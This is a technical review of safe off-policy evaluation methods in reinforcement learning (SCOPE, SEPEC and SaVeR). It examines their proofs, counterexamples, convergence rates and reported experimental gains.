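The per-decision estimator is unbiased because the solution μ always has coverage, meaning that μ(a) = 0 only if π(a)q(a) = 0. For any action with positive π(a)²r̃(a), the objective goes to infinity as μ(a) approaches zero, but it is finite at the target policy, so the solution gives every such action positive probability. For any other action, either π(a) = 0 or r̃(a) = 0, and r̃(a) = 0 implies q(a) = 0 because r̃ is at least q². As with ODI, errors in the learned values can't bias the estimate as long as those values are positive wherever the target policy acts.

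Leaving out an action with positive r̃ would be harmless in one case, when the action's value q is zero. For example, if an action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal chances, skipping it would keep the estimate unbiased and remove the noise that the action adds. Liu and colleagues rule this out by defining coverage by the extended reward instead of by q. The stricter definition is sensible in practice, because an evaluator who skips an action whose outcomes only seem to cancel will introduce a permanent bias.

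The other guarantees assume that all inputs are exact. Chen and colleagues' published proofs of feasibility and lower variance omit the induction over time steps, which is as follows.

Feasibility means that the problem has a solution in every state. Suppose that the behavior policy already meets the limit in every state at step t + 1, which is trivially true after the last step, where all costs are zero. Now use the target policy's own probabilities at step t, followed by the behavior policy. The expected cost is at most

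Σ π(a|s) [c(s, a) + (1 + ε) Σ p(s′|s, a) vᶜₜ₊₁(s′; π)] = (1 + ε) vᶜₜ(s; π) − ε Σ π(a|s) c(s, a)

Since costs are never negative, the right-hand side is at most the limit at step t. The target policy's probabilities are therefore allowed, so the problem has a solution. That solution meets the limit by construction, so the same argument applies to step t − 1. The limits at the first step then imply the bound on total expected cost.

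The argument uses non-negative costs only to drop the last term, so the signs of the costs don't matter when ε = 0, because that term vanishes. When ε > 0, negative costs can make the argument fail even if the total cost is positive. Suppose every first action has a cost of −1, perhaps because the plant earns a credit for it, and the target policy's expected cost afterward is 11. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 12.1 for the later steps and 11 for the whole episode. If the later policy's expected cost reaches its limit, the lowest possible total is 11.1, which exceeds the limit for the episode, so the problem at the first step has no solution.

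A similar induction shows that the variance is never higher than with on-policy evaluation. Suppose that Vₜ₊₁(s′; μ) ≤ Vₜ₊₁(s′; π) in every state at step t + 1. The first two terms of r̃ don't depend on the behavior policy and the third is the average later variance, so r̃ is no larger than it would be if the target policy ran from then on. At step t, the target policy's probabilities are allowed and SCOPE minimizes over everything that is allowed, so

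Σ π(a|s)² r̃ₜ(s, a) / μ(a|s) ≤ Σ π(a|s) r̃ₜ(s, a)

Subtracting vₜ(s)² from both sides shows that Vₜ(s; μ) is at most Vₜ(s; π). The single-episode variance is the average of V₀ over the starting states, plus the variance of the starting states' values. The evaluator can't change the second term, so the inequality holds for the whole episode. The two variances can be equal, as in the two-action example with ε = 0.

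The variance proof depends on the feasibility proof, because if the target policy's probabilities were forbidden in some state, SCOPE might have to choose worse ones there.

### How far does "optimal" go?

*Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025), the conference version of the paper, describes the behavior policy as optimal under safety constraints. The behavior policy is optimal in each state, given the policy for the later steps, but may be far from optimal for the evaluation as a whole.

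Suppose an episode has one decision and two equally likely starting states. In both states, the two actions have rewards 1 and 3, and the target policy chooses them with equal probability. Their costs are 1 and 2 in the first state and 2 and 1 in the second. With ε = 0, SCOPE has to run the target policy in the first state. In the second, it can use the zero-variance policy because the more informative action also has the lower cost.

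| Design at ε = 0 | Cost in first state | Cost in second state | Average cost | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| SCOPE | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 0.5 |
| Limit on total cost only | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0 |

SCOPE has a lower cost than the target policy and is more accurate. But a design that limits only the total cost can use the zero-variance policy in both states, at the same total cost as the target policy. At SCOPE's solution, λ is 8 in the first state and 0 in the second, so moving some of the cost allowance from the second state to the first would lower the variance, but the per-state rule doesn't allow this.

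With more than one decision, SCOPE can also fall short of the best policy that meets its own per-state limits. Suppose there are two decisions, and the target policy chooses between two actions with equal probability each time. In the first decision, one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. Both lead to the same state, where each action has a reward of 1, but one has no cost and the other has a cost of 1.

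With ε = 0, SCOPE starts at the second decision and chooses evenly there, because that gives zero variance. This uses the whole allowance of 0.5 and leaves nothing for the first decision, so SCOPE ends up with the target policy and a variance of 1. A better design takes the costly action at the second decision only 35% of the time. This adds a little noise but lowers the expected cost by 0.15, which is enough to take the informative first action 65% of the time. The expected cost is then 0.35 from the second decision, against a limit of 0.5, and 2 from the first, exactly at the limit. The variance is 0.12.

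The backward method misses this design because it minimizes variance at later steps without considering how earlier steps could use the cost saved. Without cost limits, this isn't a problem because lower variance at later steps can only help. Some tolerance can also remove the problem. With ε = 0.1, choosing evenly at the second decision leaves some allowance unused, and SCOPE can pass it back to the first decision. The limit there is 2.2, which permits the zero-variance policy, whose expected cost is about 2.17.

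### Why accept the stricter rule?

With a limit only on total cost, optimizing by working backward would be hard. The limit has a single multiplier λ for the whole evaluation, but the right multiplier in a given state is λ divided by the average squared importance weight of the episodes that reach it. When those weights are large, noise in that state affects the estimate more, so it is worth accepting more cost there. The weights depend on how earlier decisions are made, which hasn't been determined yet when working backward. The per-state rule avoids this problem by giving each state its own limit in advance.

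Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how limits in individual states can guarantee a limit on the total cost. They assign each state a ceiling L(s) on the expected cost still to come. In every state, a policy's immediate expected cost plus the average ceiling of the next state must not exceed L(s). Applying this condition repeatedly from the starting state shows that the policy's total expected cost is at most that state's ceiling. The conditions are linear in the action probabilities, so ordinary backward calculation still works. SCOPE's limits, (1 + ε) times the target policy's expected cost, are valid ceilings when costs are non-negative. SCOPE is slightly less restrictive because it counts the behavior policy's actual later cost instead of the ceiling, so earlier states can use any allowance that later states leave unused.

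Chow and colleagues warn that the simplest limits on individual steps are safe and easy to work with but too conservative. Their method offers a way to loosen SCOPE's rule, for example by spreading the spare allowance evenly over the remaining steps instead of in proportion to cost. For a cooling policy with an expected cost of 10 over a day of 288 steps, and ε = 0.1, the spare allowance is 1 unit for the day, or half a unit for the last 144 steps. If the target policy would incur no cost from some state at midday, SCOPE allows none either, whereas the even spread allows half a unit. The target policy also meets these limits, so the proof that variance never rises and the bound on the total still hold.

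The stricter rule also stops the behavior policy from offsetting extra harm on mild days with less harm on hot ones. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this danger of averaging "safety compensation". They train language models to give helpful answers without harmful ones, and count an answer as safe if its harm score is zero or below. If one answer scores −10 and another 5, the average is well within the limit, although the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not improve safety further. The number of unsafe answers fell when they counted only the scores above zero, because very safe answers could no longer make up for unsafe ones.

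In the example with two starting states, the total-cost design also offsets extra harm in one state with reduced harm in the other. Its expected harm in the first state is 17% higher than the target policy's. If the states are different hospital wards or different tenants, the people in the first don't benefit from the reduced harm in the second. If the states are similar days at the same plant, and the same people are exposed to the harm in both, there is less reason to give up the design's accuracy.

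## Can the design be learned while a safety budget is being spent?

SEPEC and SCOPE fix the behavior policy before the trials begin, and SCOPE needs logs to do so. An evaluator with a safe baseline but no useful logs has to learn from the trials which actions are noisy and which are unsafe. SaVeR (Safe Variance Reduction) does this by switching between the baseline and more informative policies as the data arrive. Mukherjee and colleagues prove bounds on its accuracy and on how often it must use the baseline.

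### The budget and the switching rule

SaVeR uses ReVar's estimator, which has no importance weights, so a trial of an action is equally informative whichever policy chose it. Baseline episodes therefore also help evaluate the target policy if it sometimes takes the same actions.

The evaluator knows the baseline's safety value, S(π₀), but has to estimate everyone else's. After k episodes with policies μ₁ to μₖ, the safety budget is

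Zₖ = Σ (Ŝ(μᵢ) − βᵢ) − (1 − ε) k S(π₀), summing over episodes i = 1 to k

Here Ŝ(μᵢ) is the estimated safety value of the policy in episode i, and βᵢ is a margin for error that shrinks as trials accumulate. With K episodes planned, SaVeR chooses the next policy as follows:

- If the budget is negative, run the baseline.
- If the budget is zero or more and this is one of the first √K episodes, run an exploration policy, such as one that picks actions at random.
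- Otherwise, run the informative policy, which follows ReVar's formula with the current noise estimates.

The exploration policy is used to learn about safety. Choosing actions according to how noisy they are would leave low-noise actions almost untried, so the evaluator would know little about their safety. But √K exploratory episodes may be far too few. Suppose a one-step problem has three actions, and the two safest differ in safety value by 0.1. For K = 10,000 trials and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 6,750 exploratory trials, while the √K rule allows at most 100.

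The long-run share of informative episodes depends on how much safety each one gives up. If μ is the informative policy and is less safe than the baseline,

share of informative episodes ≤ ε S(π₀) / (S(π₀) − S(μ))

If the baseline policy has a safety value of 1, the informative policy has a safety value of 0.5, and ε = 0.2, the informative policy can run in at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of episodes. Each informative episode lowers the safety budget by 0.3, and each baseline episode raises it by 0.2.

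The table tracks the budget when the evaluator knows these values exactly. It compares SaVeR's rule with that of Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB algorithm, which first checks whether a risky choice could make the budget negative.

| Episode | SaVeR's rule | Budget afterward | Checking ahead | Budget afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informative | −0.3 | Baseline | 0.2 |
| 2 | Baseline | −0.1 | Baseline | 0.4 |
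| 3 | Baseline | 0.1 | Informative | 0.1 |
| 4 | Informative | −0.2 | Baseline | 0.3 |
| 5 | Baseline | 0 | Informative | 0 |

Both patterns then repeat, and both reach the full 40%. But SaVeR's rule takes effect only once the budget is negative, so the running total is below its limit after three of every five episodes, even though the limit is stated to hold after every episode.

The shortfall is small, since it never exceeds the loss from a single episode. SaVeR's error margins also usually keep the estimated budget below the true one, which leaves a reserve that grows over time, but the first episode has no such reserve. A simple fix is to run an informative policy only when the budget could cover the worst possible episode. If safety values can't be negative, this requires a budget of (1 − ε)S(π₀), which is 0.8 here and takes four baseline episodes at the start to build up.

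Some methods allow the safety budget to go negative temporarily. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares an algorithm that keeps the budget positive at every step with one that must do so only at preset checkpoints.

### When the ideal policy is too unsafe

Mukherjee and colleagues show that in some problems no safe method can approach the accuracy of the unconstrained oracle, which knows the noise levels and ignores the safety limit. Their example is a one-step problem with three actions, which the target policy chooses with equal probability.

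| Action | Safety value | Reward variance | Ideal share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.001 | 5.6% |
| Safest | 0.5 + ε | 0.001 | 5.6% |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0.25 | 88.8% |

The ideal shares of trials are proportional to the actions' standard deviations, which are about 0.032, 0.032 and 0.5. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the unsafe action, so the oracle assigns almost all its trials to that action.

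Now set ε = 0.1. The average safety value has to be at least 0.45, and the safest action has a value of 0.6. Even if the safest action is used in all the remaining trials, the unsafe action's share x must satisfy 0.6(1 − x) ≥ 0.45, so it can be used in at most 25% of trials, no matter how many are run.

If the three actions have shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of n trials, the MSE is

(1/n) × (1/9) × (0.001/p₁ + 0.001/p₂ + 0.25/p₃)

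The next table multiplies the MSE by n, so that the results don't depend on the number of trials.

| Design at ε = 0.1 | Baseline, safest and unsafe shares | Safe? | n × MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained oracle | 5.6%, 5.6%, 88.8% | No | 0.035 |
| On-policy | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | No | 0.084 |
| Best safe shares | 3.8%, 71.9%, 24.4% | Yes | 0.117 |
| Oracle's policy alternating with the baseline | 89.2%, 0.6%, 10.1% | Yes | 0.292 |

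The best safe design has an MSE of 0.117/n, about 3.3 times the oracle's 0.035/n, so its excess error is 0.082/n. The excess could fall faster than 1/n only if the design's shares approached the ideal ones, which the safety limit prevents.

(The published proof uses ε = 1/4 and treats the variances as if they were standard deviations, which puts the ideal share of the unsafe action at 99%. It also gives that action 37.5% of trials when the limit would allow up to 50%. The conclusion survives both slips, since the ideal share is above 50% either way.)

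The same argument applies to any one-step problem where the safety limit matters, because those are the problems in which the ideal shares break the limit.

The last row of the table shows a separate weakness of SaVeR. When its safety budget runs out, it always turns to the baseline, even if another action would refill the budget faster. In this example, the safest action adds 0.15 to the budget per trial, while the baseline adds only 0.05. Alternating between the oracle's policy and the baseline leaves only 10% of trials for the unsafe action, and the MSE is about 2.5 times that of the best safe shares of trials. Learning the noise levels more precisely would not close this gap. An evaluator who had learned the safety values could do better by giving safety a weight in the objective, as SCOPE does for cost, and solving for the best shares.

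### Which problems are tractable?

To exclude problems like this one, Mukherjee and colleagues introduce a tractability condition. Let S⁻ be the lowest safety value that any policy can have, and let g = 1 − S⁻/S(π₀) be the fraction of the baseline's safety value that this worst policy gives up. Running it in m episodes out of n, and the baseline in the rest, meets the limit if mg ≤ εn. They take the number of informative episodes needed to be about C(n − √n), where C is the largest ideal share of any action. The requirement is then

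C (n − √n) g ≤ εn

The published condition turns this into a minimum number of trials:

√n ≥ (g/ε) / (Cg/ε − 1), where Cg/ε is greater than 1

This inequality points the wrong way, because the last step of the derivation divides by a negative number without reversing it. For the three-action example with ε = 0.1, g is 1 and C is 0.89, so the right-hand side is about 1.3. Under the inequality as stated, this example would count as tractable from the second trial on, even though no safe method can handle it.

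Read correctly, the requirement holds for every n if Cg ≤ ε, and otherwise fails once n is large. This is expected, because a cap on the share of unsafe trials applies however much data is collected. Even this version can be met by an unsafe policy, because it depends only on the action with the largest share. Suppose the baseline action is almost noiseless, and eleven other actions are equally noisy and have a safety value of 0. Each of the eleven has an ideal share of about 9%, which meets the requirement at ε = 0.1, although the ideal policy would take an unsafe action on nearly every trial.

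A more direct condition is that the ideal policy, μ*, should itself be safe enough:

S(μ*) ≥ (1 − ε) S(π₀)

In the three-action example, this requires ε to be at least 0.80. When the condition holds, the evaluator needs the baseline only to build a reserve and allow for estimation errors. The loss of efficiency from the safety constraint can then shrink as the evaluation goes on.

### How fast does the excess error fall?

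The main accuracy result for tractable trees is that SaVeR's excess error after n steps of data is at most of order log(n)/n^(3/2). The MSE itself falls more slowly, at a rate of 1/n, as it does for the oracle and for on-policy evaluation.

Suppose the oracle's MSE is 4/n and a learner's excess error is 40/n^(3/2). After 100 steps, the excess equals the oracle's MSE and doubles the total. After 10,000 steps it adds 10%, and after a million steps 1%. On-policy evaluation's excess usually falls only as 1/n, so it does not shrink relative to the oracle's MSE. Mukherjee and colleagues instead compare the n^(−3/2) rate with the 1/n rate of on-policy MSE, which is less useful because it sets one method's excess against another's total.

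The bound on SaVeR's MSE has three parts:

MSE ≤ M²/n + (M²/n)(C₁ + H₂)² + C₂/n^(3/2), leaving out logarithms

M²/n is the unconstrained oracle's MSE. The middle term accounts for the episodes run on the baseline, and the last term accounts for errors in the estimated noise levels. C₁ and C₂ grow with the size of the problem, and H₂ measures how much taking the informative actions reduces safety.

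Getting the excess error from this bound requires subtracting the MSE of a safe oracle. The paper's safe oracle knows the noise levels but follows the same switching rule as SaVeR. There is no formula for its exact MSE, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtract an upper bound on it. The first two terms appear in both bounds and cancel, leaving the n^(−3/2) term.

This makes the benchmark very easy to beat. With the noise levels of the three-action example, the upper bound on the oracle's MSE is more than 11/n, while on-policy evaluation has an MSE of 0.084/n. On-policy evaluation would therefore have a negative excess error. A method could satisfy the theorem while being many times less accurate than the best safe design at every sample size.

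### The lower bound

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a lower bound, meaning a floor on the excess error that applies to every method. It assumes a target policy that chooses all actions equally often. For problems with A actions, N states and T steps per episode, the floor is, up to a constant,

one-step problems: max{A^(1/3), H² A^(2/3)} / n^(3/2)

sequences: max{T√(NA), H² T² NA} / n^(3/2)

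The first quantity in each pair is the difficulty of learning the noise levels without any safety limit. For sequences, the proof considers two trees that differ only in the noise at one state, so a learner has to visit that state many times to tell which tree it is in. The second quantity adds the effect of the limit through a hardness parameter,

H = 1 + |S(μ*) − S(π₀)| / (ε S(π₀))

The hardness H falls as ε increases when the formula includes the absolute value, contrary to the paper's discussion. With safety values of 1 for the baseline and 0.5 for the ideal policy, H is 6 at ε = 0.1, 3.5 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.5. This is expected, since a looser limit should make the problem easier. The main text prints the formula without the absolute value, which makes H rise in this example from −4 to −1.5 to 0. But a negative hardness has no sensible meaning, and the bound uses H², which still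 falls over this range.

The proof leaves uncertain how much the safety limit adds to the floor, because parts of it take the smaller of the two quantities instead of the larger. The smaller is always the one without the safety limit, since H is at least 1.

The upper and lower bounds have the same power of n, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe them as matching. But the lower bound measures excess error against the oracle's true MSE, while the upper bound measures it against the looser benchmark. They acknowledge in an appendix that the bounds aren't directly comparable, and leave the missing step as a conjecture.

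### Is n^(−3/2) the right rate?

For one-step problems without a safety limit, the lower bound comes from Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*. They study how to estimate the average of a function by dividing its domain into regions and choosing how often to sample each. The regions correspond to actions, and their sizes correspond to the target policy's probabilities. SaVeR's paper quotes the lower bound as proportional to n^(−3/2), but the original result is n^(−4/3), which is higher. Carpentier and Munos also show that an existing algorithm achieves the n^(−4/3) rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

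An action with no noise shows where the exponent 4/3 comes from. The learner doesn't know this, so it adds a margin of about 1/√m to the estimated standard deviation after m trials. It keeps trying the action until the margin divided by m falls to about 1/n, the level at which the other actions are equally worth trying. That happens at m ≈ n^(2/3). These trials are a fraction n^(−1/3) of the total, and wasting them raises the MSE by roughly the same fraction. Since the MSE is proportional to 1/n, the excess is proportional to n^(−4/3).

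If every action has a fixed amount of noise, learning the design adds much less error. The estimated standard deviations are then off by about 1/√n, and so are the shares. The MSE is nearly flat around the best shares, so small errors in them barely raise it. With two equally noisy actions that the target policy takes equally often, a 55–45 split instead of 50–50 raises the MSE by only 1%. The relative increase is proportional to the square of the error in the shares, and therefore to 1/n. Since the MSE itself is also proportional to 1/n, the excess is proportional to n^(−2).

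*An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) proves a rate of this kind. The learner chooses which of several groups to sample next in order to estimate each group's average accurately. One criterion is the sum of the variances of these averages. Minimizing this sum becomes the policy-evaluation problem if each group's data are multiplied by the target policy's probability. Under this criterion, the excess relative to the oracle is at most of order log(n)/n.

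The table shows the extra MSE implied by each rate, as a percentage of the oracle's MSE. It sets all constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms, so only the trends are meaningful.

| Excess error | Where it arises | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1) | The safety limit rules out the ideal shares | 100% | 100% |
| n^(−4/3) | Worst case without a safety limit | 4.6% | 1% |
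| n^(−3/2) | SaVeR's theorem | 1% | 0.1% |
| n^(−2) | Fixed noise levels without a safety limit | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

These results are compatible because the hardest problem in the worst case can change with the number of trials, n, while SaVeR's upper bound and the result of Aznag and colleagues apply to one fixed problem as n increases. For example, the worst-case problem may have an action whose noise shrinks as n grows.

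SaVeR's lower bound is harder to reconcile with these results. Its proof for one-step problems assumes that every standard deviation is at least 1/16, which excludes the nearly noiseless actions that cause the slow worst-case rate. For the remaining problems, the faster n^(−2) rate suggests that a lower bound of n^(−3/2) is too high.

The top row matters most to an evaluator because a binding safety limit can raise the MSE by a fixed percentage, however much data is collected. Under all the other rates, the extra error from learning the noise levels shrinks with more data.

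### What does the safety theorem bound?

The safety theorem bounds the number of episodes after which the estimated budget is negative. Each of these episodes is followed by a baseline episode, so the theorem in effect limits how often SaVeR falls back on the baseline. It doesn't rule out a negative budget or limit how negative the budget can get.

The leading term of the bound is proportional to n. For a one-step problem in which the baseline is the safest action, it is

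n × Σ μ*(a) (S(π₀) − S(a)) / (2ε S(π₀))

where μ*(a) is the ideal share of action a and S(a) is its safety value. With values of 1 for the baseline and 0.5 for a single informative action, and ε = 0.2, this is 1.25n times the informative action's ideal share. If that share is 30%, the budget may be negative after up to 37.5% of the trials. If it is above 80%, the bound exceeds n and is no restriction at all.

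A second result compares the number of episodes SaVeR spends with a negative budget to the safe oracle's count. The main text gives an excess of order log(n)/√n, while the appendix gives log(n)/n^(3/2). Both shrink to zero, so for large n the bound for SaVeR is less than one episode above the bound for the oracle. The two counts can still grow in proportion to n, because the oracle follows the same switching rule as SaVeR and runs the baseline only after the budget goes negative.

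An evaluator who needs the limit to hold after every episode should therefore add a reserve or check ahead. Neither change has to lower the long-run share of informative episodes, as the 40% example shows.

### From trees to layered problems

The theorems cover only trees, where each state has a single path leading to it. The number of states in a tree grows very quickly with the number of decisions. With two actions and deterministic transitions, four decisions need 15 states, and an hour of decisions made every five minutes needs 4,095. A full day would need more states than any computer could store.

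The accuracy theorem's data requirement grows even faster. The theorem applies only if n, divided by a logarithmic factor, is at least 32(TNA²)². For the 15-state tree, TNA² is 240, so the guarantee at 95% confidence starts at about 79 million steps.

For more general problems, Mukherjee and colleagues arrange the states in layers, one for each step of the episode. An action can lead to any state in the next layer, so several paths can reach the same state. Any finite-horizon problem fits this form if the state includes the time. SaVeR keeps the same switching rule and computes the informative policy by working backward through the layers with ReVar's tree formula. As with ReVar, this is only an approximation when several paths reach the same state.

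The approximation can waste part of the safety budget. Suppose the first decision is between a safe action and an unsafe one, which the target policy takes equally often. The safe action's reward has a variance of 4 and the unsafe action's reward has none. Both actions lead to the same state, where later noise adds 400 to each action's term in the tree formula. The formula divides trials in proportion to √404 and √400, so about half go to the unsafe action. But one trial is enough to learn a reward that never varies, and every episode reaches the noisy state anyway. Further trials of the unsafe action use up the safety budget without making the estimate more accurate.

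The safety calculation is correct however many paths lead to a state, because a policy's expected safety value follows the same backward equation as its expected reward. Errors in the tree formula therefore affect how well SaVeR spends its safety budget, but not how it calculates that budget.

SaVeR also lowered the MSE in a simulated grid world with overlapping paths, but no theorem covers that case. In the ReVar paper, Mukherjee and colleagues left relaxing the tree structure to future work, along with function approximation for problems with too many states to list. Two years later, the SaVeR paper also left more general problems to future work.

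## How large are the gains in experiments?

The papers introducing SCOPE, SEPEC and SaVeR report tests only in simulations and on recorded data sets. Chen and colleagues found that SCOPE matched the accuracy of on-policy evaluation at a total cost 25% to 58% lower. The SEPEC and SaVeR results are presented as graphs, which show which method did better but not exactly by how much.

### Counting accuracy and cost together

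To match the accuracy of n on-policy episodes, a method with relative variance V needs about nV episodes. If each of them costs C times as much as an episode of the target policy, then

total cost compared with on-policy evaluation = V × C

A method can reduce variance and still increase total cost. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, ODI had a relative variance of 0.811, so it needed 811 episodes to match 1,000 on-policy ones. But each episode had 1.397 times the cost of an on-policy episode, which brought ODI's total to about 1,133, compared with 1,000 for on-policy evaluation. ODI would have broken even at 1/0.811, or about 1.23, times the on-policy cost per episode. SCOPE needed slightly more episodes than ODI, 835, but each had 0.897 times the on-policy cost, for a total of about 749.

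Chen and colleagues also report the totals directly: 1,136 for ODI and 746 for SCOPE. Small differences like these are expected because all the figures are averages over many target policies, and an average of products isn't exactly the product of the averages.

A method can lower the total cost while causing more harm in each episode. On Inverted Pendulum, a simulated cart that balances a pole, ODI's total cost was 39% lower than on-policy evaluation's, but its cost per episode was 74% higher.

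### SCOPE in gridworlds and on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues set ε = 0 in all their tests, which required SCOPE's expected cost to be no higher than the target policy's. In the gridworlds, an agent moves around a 10×10 board for 10 steps or a 30×30 board for 30 steps. Counting each time step separately gives 1,000 or 27,000 states. The agent makes its chosen move 90% of the time and a random move otherwise. The rewards and costs are randomly generated.

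The five robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for 100 steps per episode. Each environment has 30 target policies, from poor to well trained, and Chen and colleagues evaluated each policy in 30 independent runs. In the gridworlds, they measured errors against a "true" value estimated from a million on-policy episodes.

SCOPE learned its inputs from 1,000 logged episodes produced by 30 other policies. In the larger gridworld, these logs contain 30,000 steps, but there are 108,000 state-action combinations, so at least 72% of them never appear in the logs. A small neural network had to fill in the missing combinations. Chen and colleagues tuned the network on the logs alone and used the same settings in every test, so tuning required no new trials.

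The first table gives the variance and the cost per episode, both as multiples of the on-policy figures. The gridworld costs per episode are calculated from the reported totals.

| Environment | Variance: SCOPE | Variance: ODI | Variance: ROS | Cost: SCOPE | Cost: ODI | Cost: ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 1,000 states | 0.547 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.86 | 1.60 | 1.09 |
| Gridworld, 27,000 states | 0.575 | 0.484 | 0.987 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 1.06 |
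| Ant | 0.835 | 0.811 | 1.032 | 0.897 | 1.397 | 1.033 |
| Hopper | 0.596 | 0.542 | 1.005 | 0.930 | 1.523 | 1.021 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 0.778 | 0.724 | 0.992 | 0.876 | 1.399 | 1.012 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.439 | 0.351 | 0.900 | 0.961 | 1.743 | 0.990 |
| Walker | 0.728 | 0.696 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 1.485 | 1.061 |

The second table gives the total cost of matching 1,000 on-policy episodes. The sign ≈ marks a product of the two figures above.

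| Environment | SCOPE | ODI | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 1,000 states | 472 | 738 | 1,035 |
| Gridworld, 27,000 states | 487 | 765 | 1,049 |
| Ant | 746 | 1,136 | ≈ 1,066 |
| Hopper | ≈ 554 | ≈ 825 | ≈ 1,026 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | ≈ 682 | ≈ 1,013 | ≈ 1,004 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 425 | ≈ 612 | ≈ 891 |
| Walker | ≈ 694 | ≈ 1,034 | ≈ 963 |

(The paper's main text gives different gridworld totals, 425 for SCOPE and 880 for ODI. The table uses the figures in the appendix, which also shows how they translate into savings. SCOPE has the lowest total either way.)

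SCOPE achieved 80% to 89% of ODI's variance reduction across environments, and its episodes had 4% to 15% lower cost than the target policy's. ODI's episodes had 40% to 74% higher cost than the target policy's, which outweighed ODI's gain in accuracy on three of the five robots.

At ε = 0, a method that used its whole cost allowance would have a cost of 1 per episode. SCOPE's cost is lower because it limits cost separately in each state, which leaves some of the allowance unused.

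ROS made little difference, and its cost was close to the target policy's, as expected. Chen and colleagues say ROS has a much larger cost than on-policy evaluation on the robots, but in their figures its cost ranges from 1% lower to 6% higher.

### How realistic are these tests?

In the robot experiments, the cost is the size of the motor commands. Chen and colleagues chose it because large commands cause sudden movements, which may be dangerous. But a robot can fall over while using small commands, and this cost wouldn't count the fall. This cost is also easy to learn, since every logged step provides an example. Harm that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would be much harder to predict from 1,000 logged episodes.

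SCOPE also controlled only one motor in each robot. The method needs a finite list of actions, so Chen and colleagues divided the first dimension of the action into discrete choices and left the others to the target policy. Ant has eight motors, so the evaluator designed the behavior of one and treated the other seven as part of the environment. The inverted pendulum has only one motor, which may partly explain why SCOPE reduced the variance by 56% there and by only 17% on Ant. It can't be the whole explanation, because the double pendulum also has one motor and the reduction there was 22%.

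ODI raised the cost per episode by about 60% in both gridworlds, which is puzzling. If the random costs were unrelated to the random rewards, and the target policies did not have lower costs than average, a design that ignores cost would be about as likely to lower the cost per episode as to raise it. Either the informative actions tended to have high costs, or the target policies already favored low-cost actions. SCOPE's advantage over ODI depends on this, and could be much smaller in a problem where cost and information are unrelated.

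Average costs also can't show whether SCOPE met its limit for every target policy. An average of 0.90 could mean that all 30 policies were at 0.90, or that 27 were at 0.85 and three were at 1.35. Errors in the learned inputs could cause violations for particular policies.

Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate of a variance. If each run gives one normally distributed error, the estimated variance for one target policy has a standard error of about 26%. Averaging over 30 similar policies reduces this to about 5%. SCOPE's gains over on-policy evaluation are much larger than that, but the difference between SCOPE and ODI on Ant (0.835 against 0.811) may be noise.

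The totals leave out the cost of collecting the logs. If an evaluator had to collect 1,000 episodes specially, at the same cost per episode as the target policy's, SCOPE would have to replace about 1,900 on-policy episodes in the smaller gridworld, or about 3,900 on Ant, to recover that cost. The cost is easier to recover if the same logs are used for many evaluations, as they were here for 30 target policies.

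### SEPEC on ten actions and on handwritten digits

Wan and colleagues test SEPEC on one-step problems. Their main simulation has ten actions and 500 trials. They drew each action's average reward at random between 0 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. A coin toss decided whether the target policy would tend to be better or worse than the baseline. They repeated this 2,000 times for each tolerance and measured three things:

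- the root mean squared error of the estimated difference between the two policies
- the power to detect that the target policy is better, when it is
- the safety loss, which is how far the total expected reward of the 500 trials falls below (1 − ε) times the baseline's

SEPEC had lower error and higher power than the two other safe designs: the usual mixture of the target and baseline policies, and Zhu and Kveton's Safe Optimal Design. Its safety loss was negligible.

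Wan and colleagues also tried an A/B test, which gives half the trials to each policy, and uniform sampling, which takes every action equally often. At very low tolerances, both were slightly more accurate than SEPEC but often broke the safety limit. A version of SEPEC without the limit was more accurate than either, so the A/B test did better than SEPEC only because it ignored the limit.

An A/B test meets the limit only if the target policy's value is at least 1 − 2ε times the baseline's. In the simulated problems where the target tends to be worse, typical values are about 0.50 for the target and 0.58 for the baseline, so the A/B test breaks the limit when ε is below about 0.07. At ε = 0.05, the limit requires a total expected reward of about 277 over 500 trials, and the A/B test would fall about 6 short. The shortfall is small on average, but some target policies are far worse than the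 typical one.

The results were similar with 30 contexts and with a linear model in which 100 actions share five features. In the linear case, the safety limit reduced accuracy very little, because trials of safe actions also provide information about the other actions.

Two features of the main simulation favor SEPEC. First, SEPEC's design assumes that every action has about the same average squared reward. This holds almost exactly in the simulation, where the noise variance is 9 and average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average squared reward ranges only from 9 to 10.

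Second, SEPEC started with accurate information about the rewards. Its confidence region combined 100 logged trials with a prior, an initial belief about each action's reward. As printed, the prior is centered on the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With this much noise, ten logged trials of an action add only about 4% to the precision, so the region comes almost entirely from the prior. Its center is very close to the true reward, and it extends about 0.55 on either side. The true rewards are practically certain to be inside such a region, so the negligible safety loss is weak evidence of how safe SEPEC would be with a region based mainly on data.

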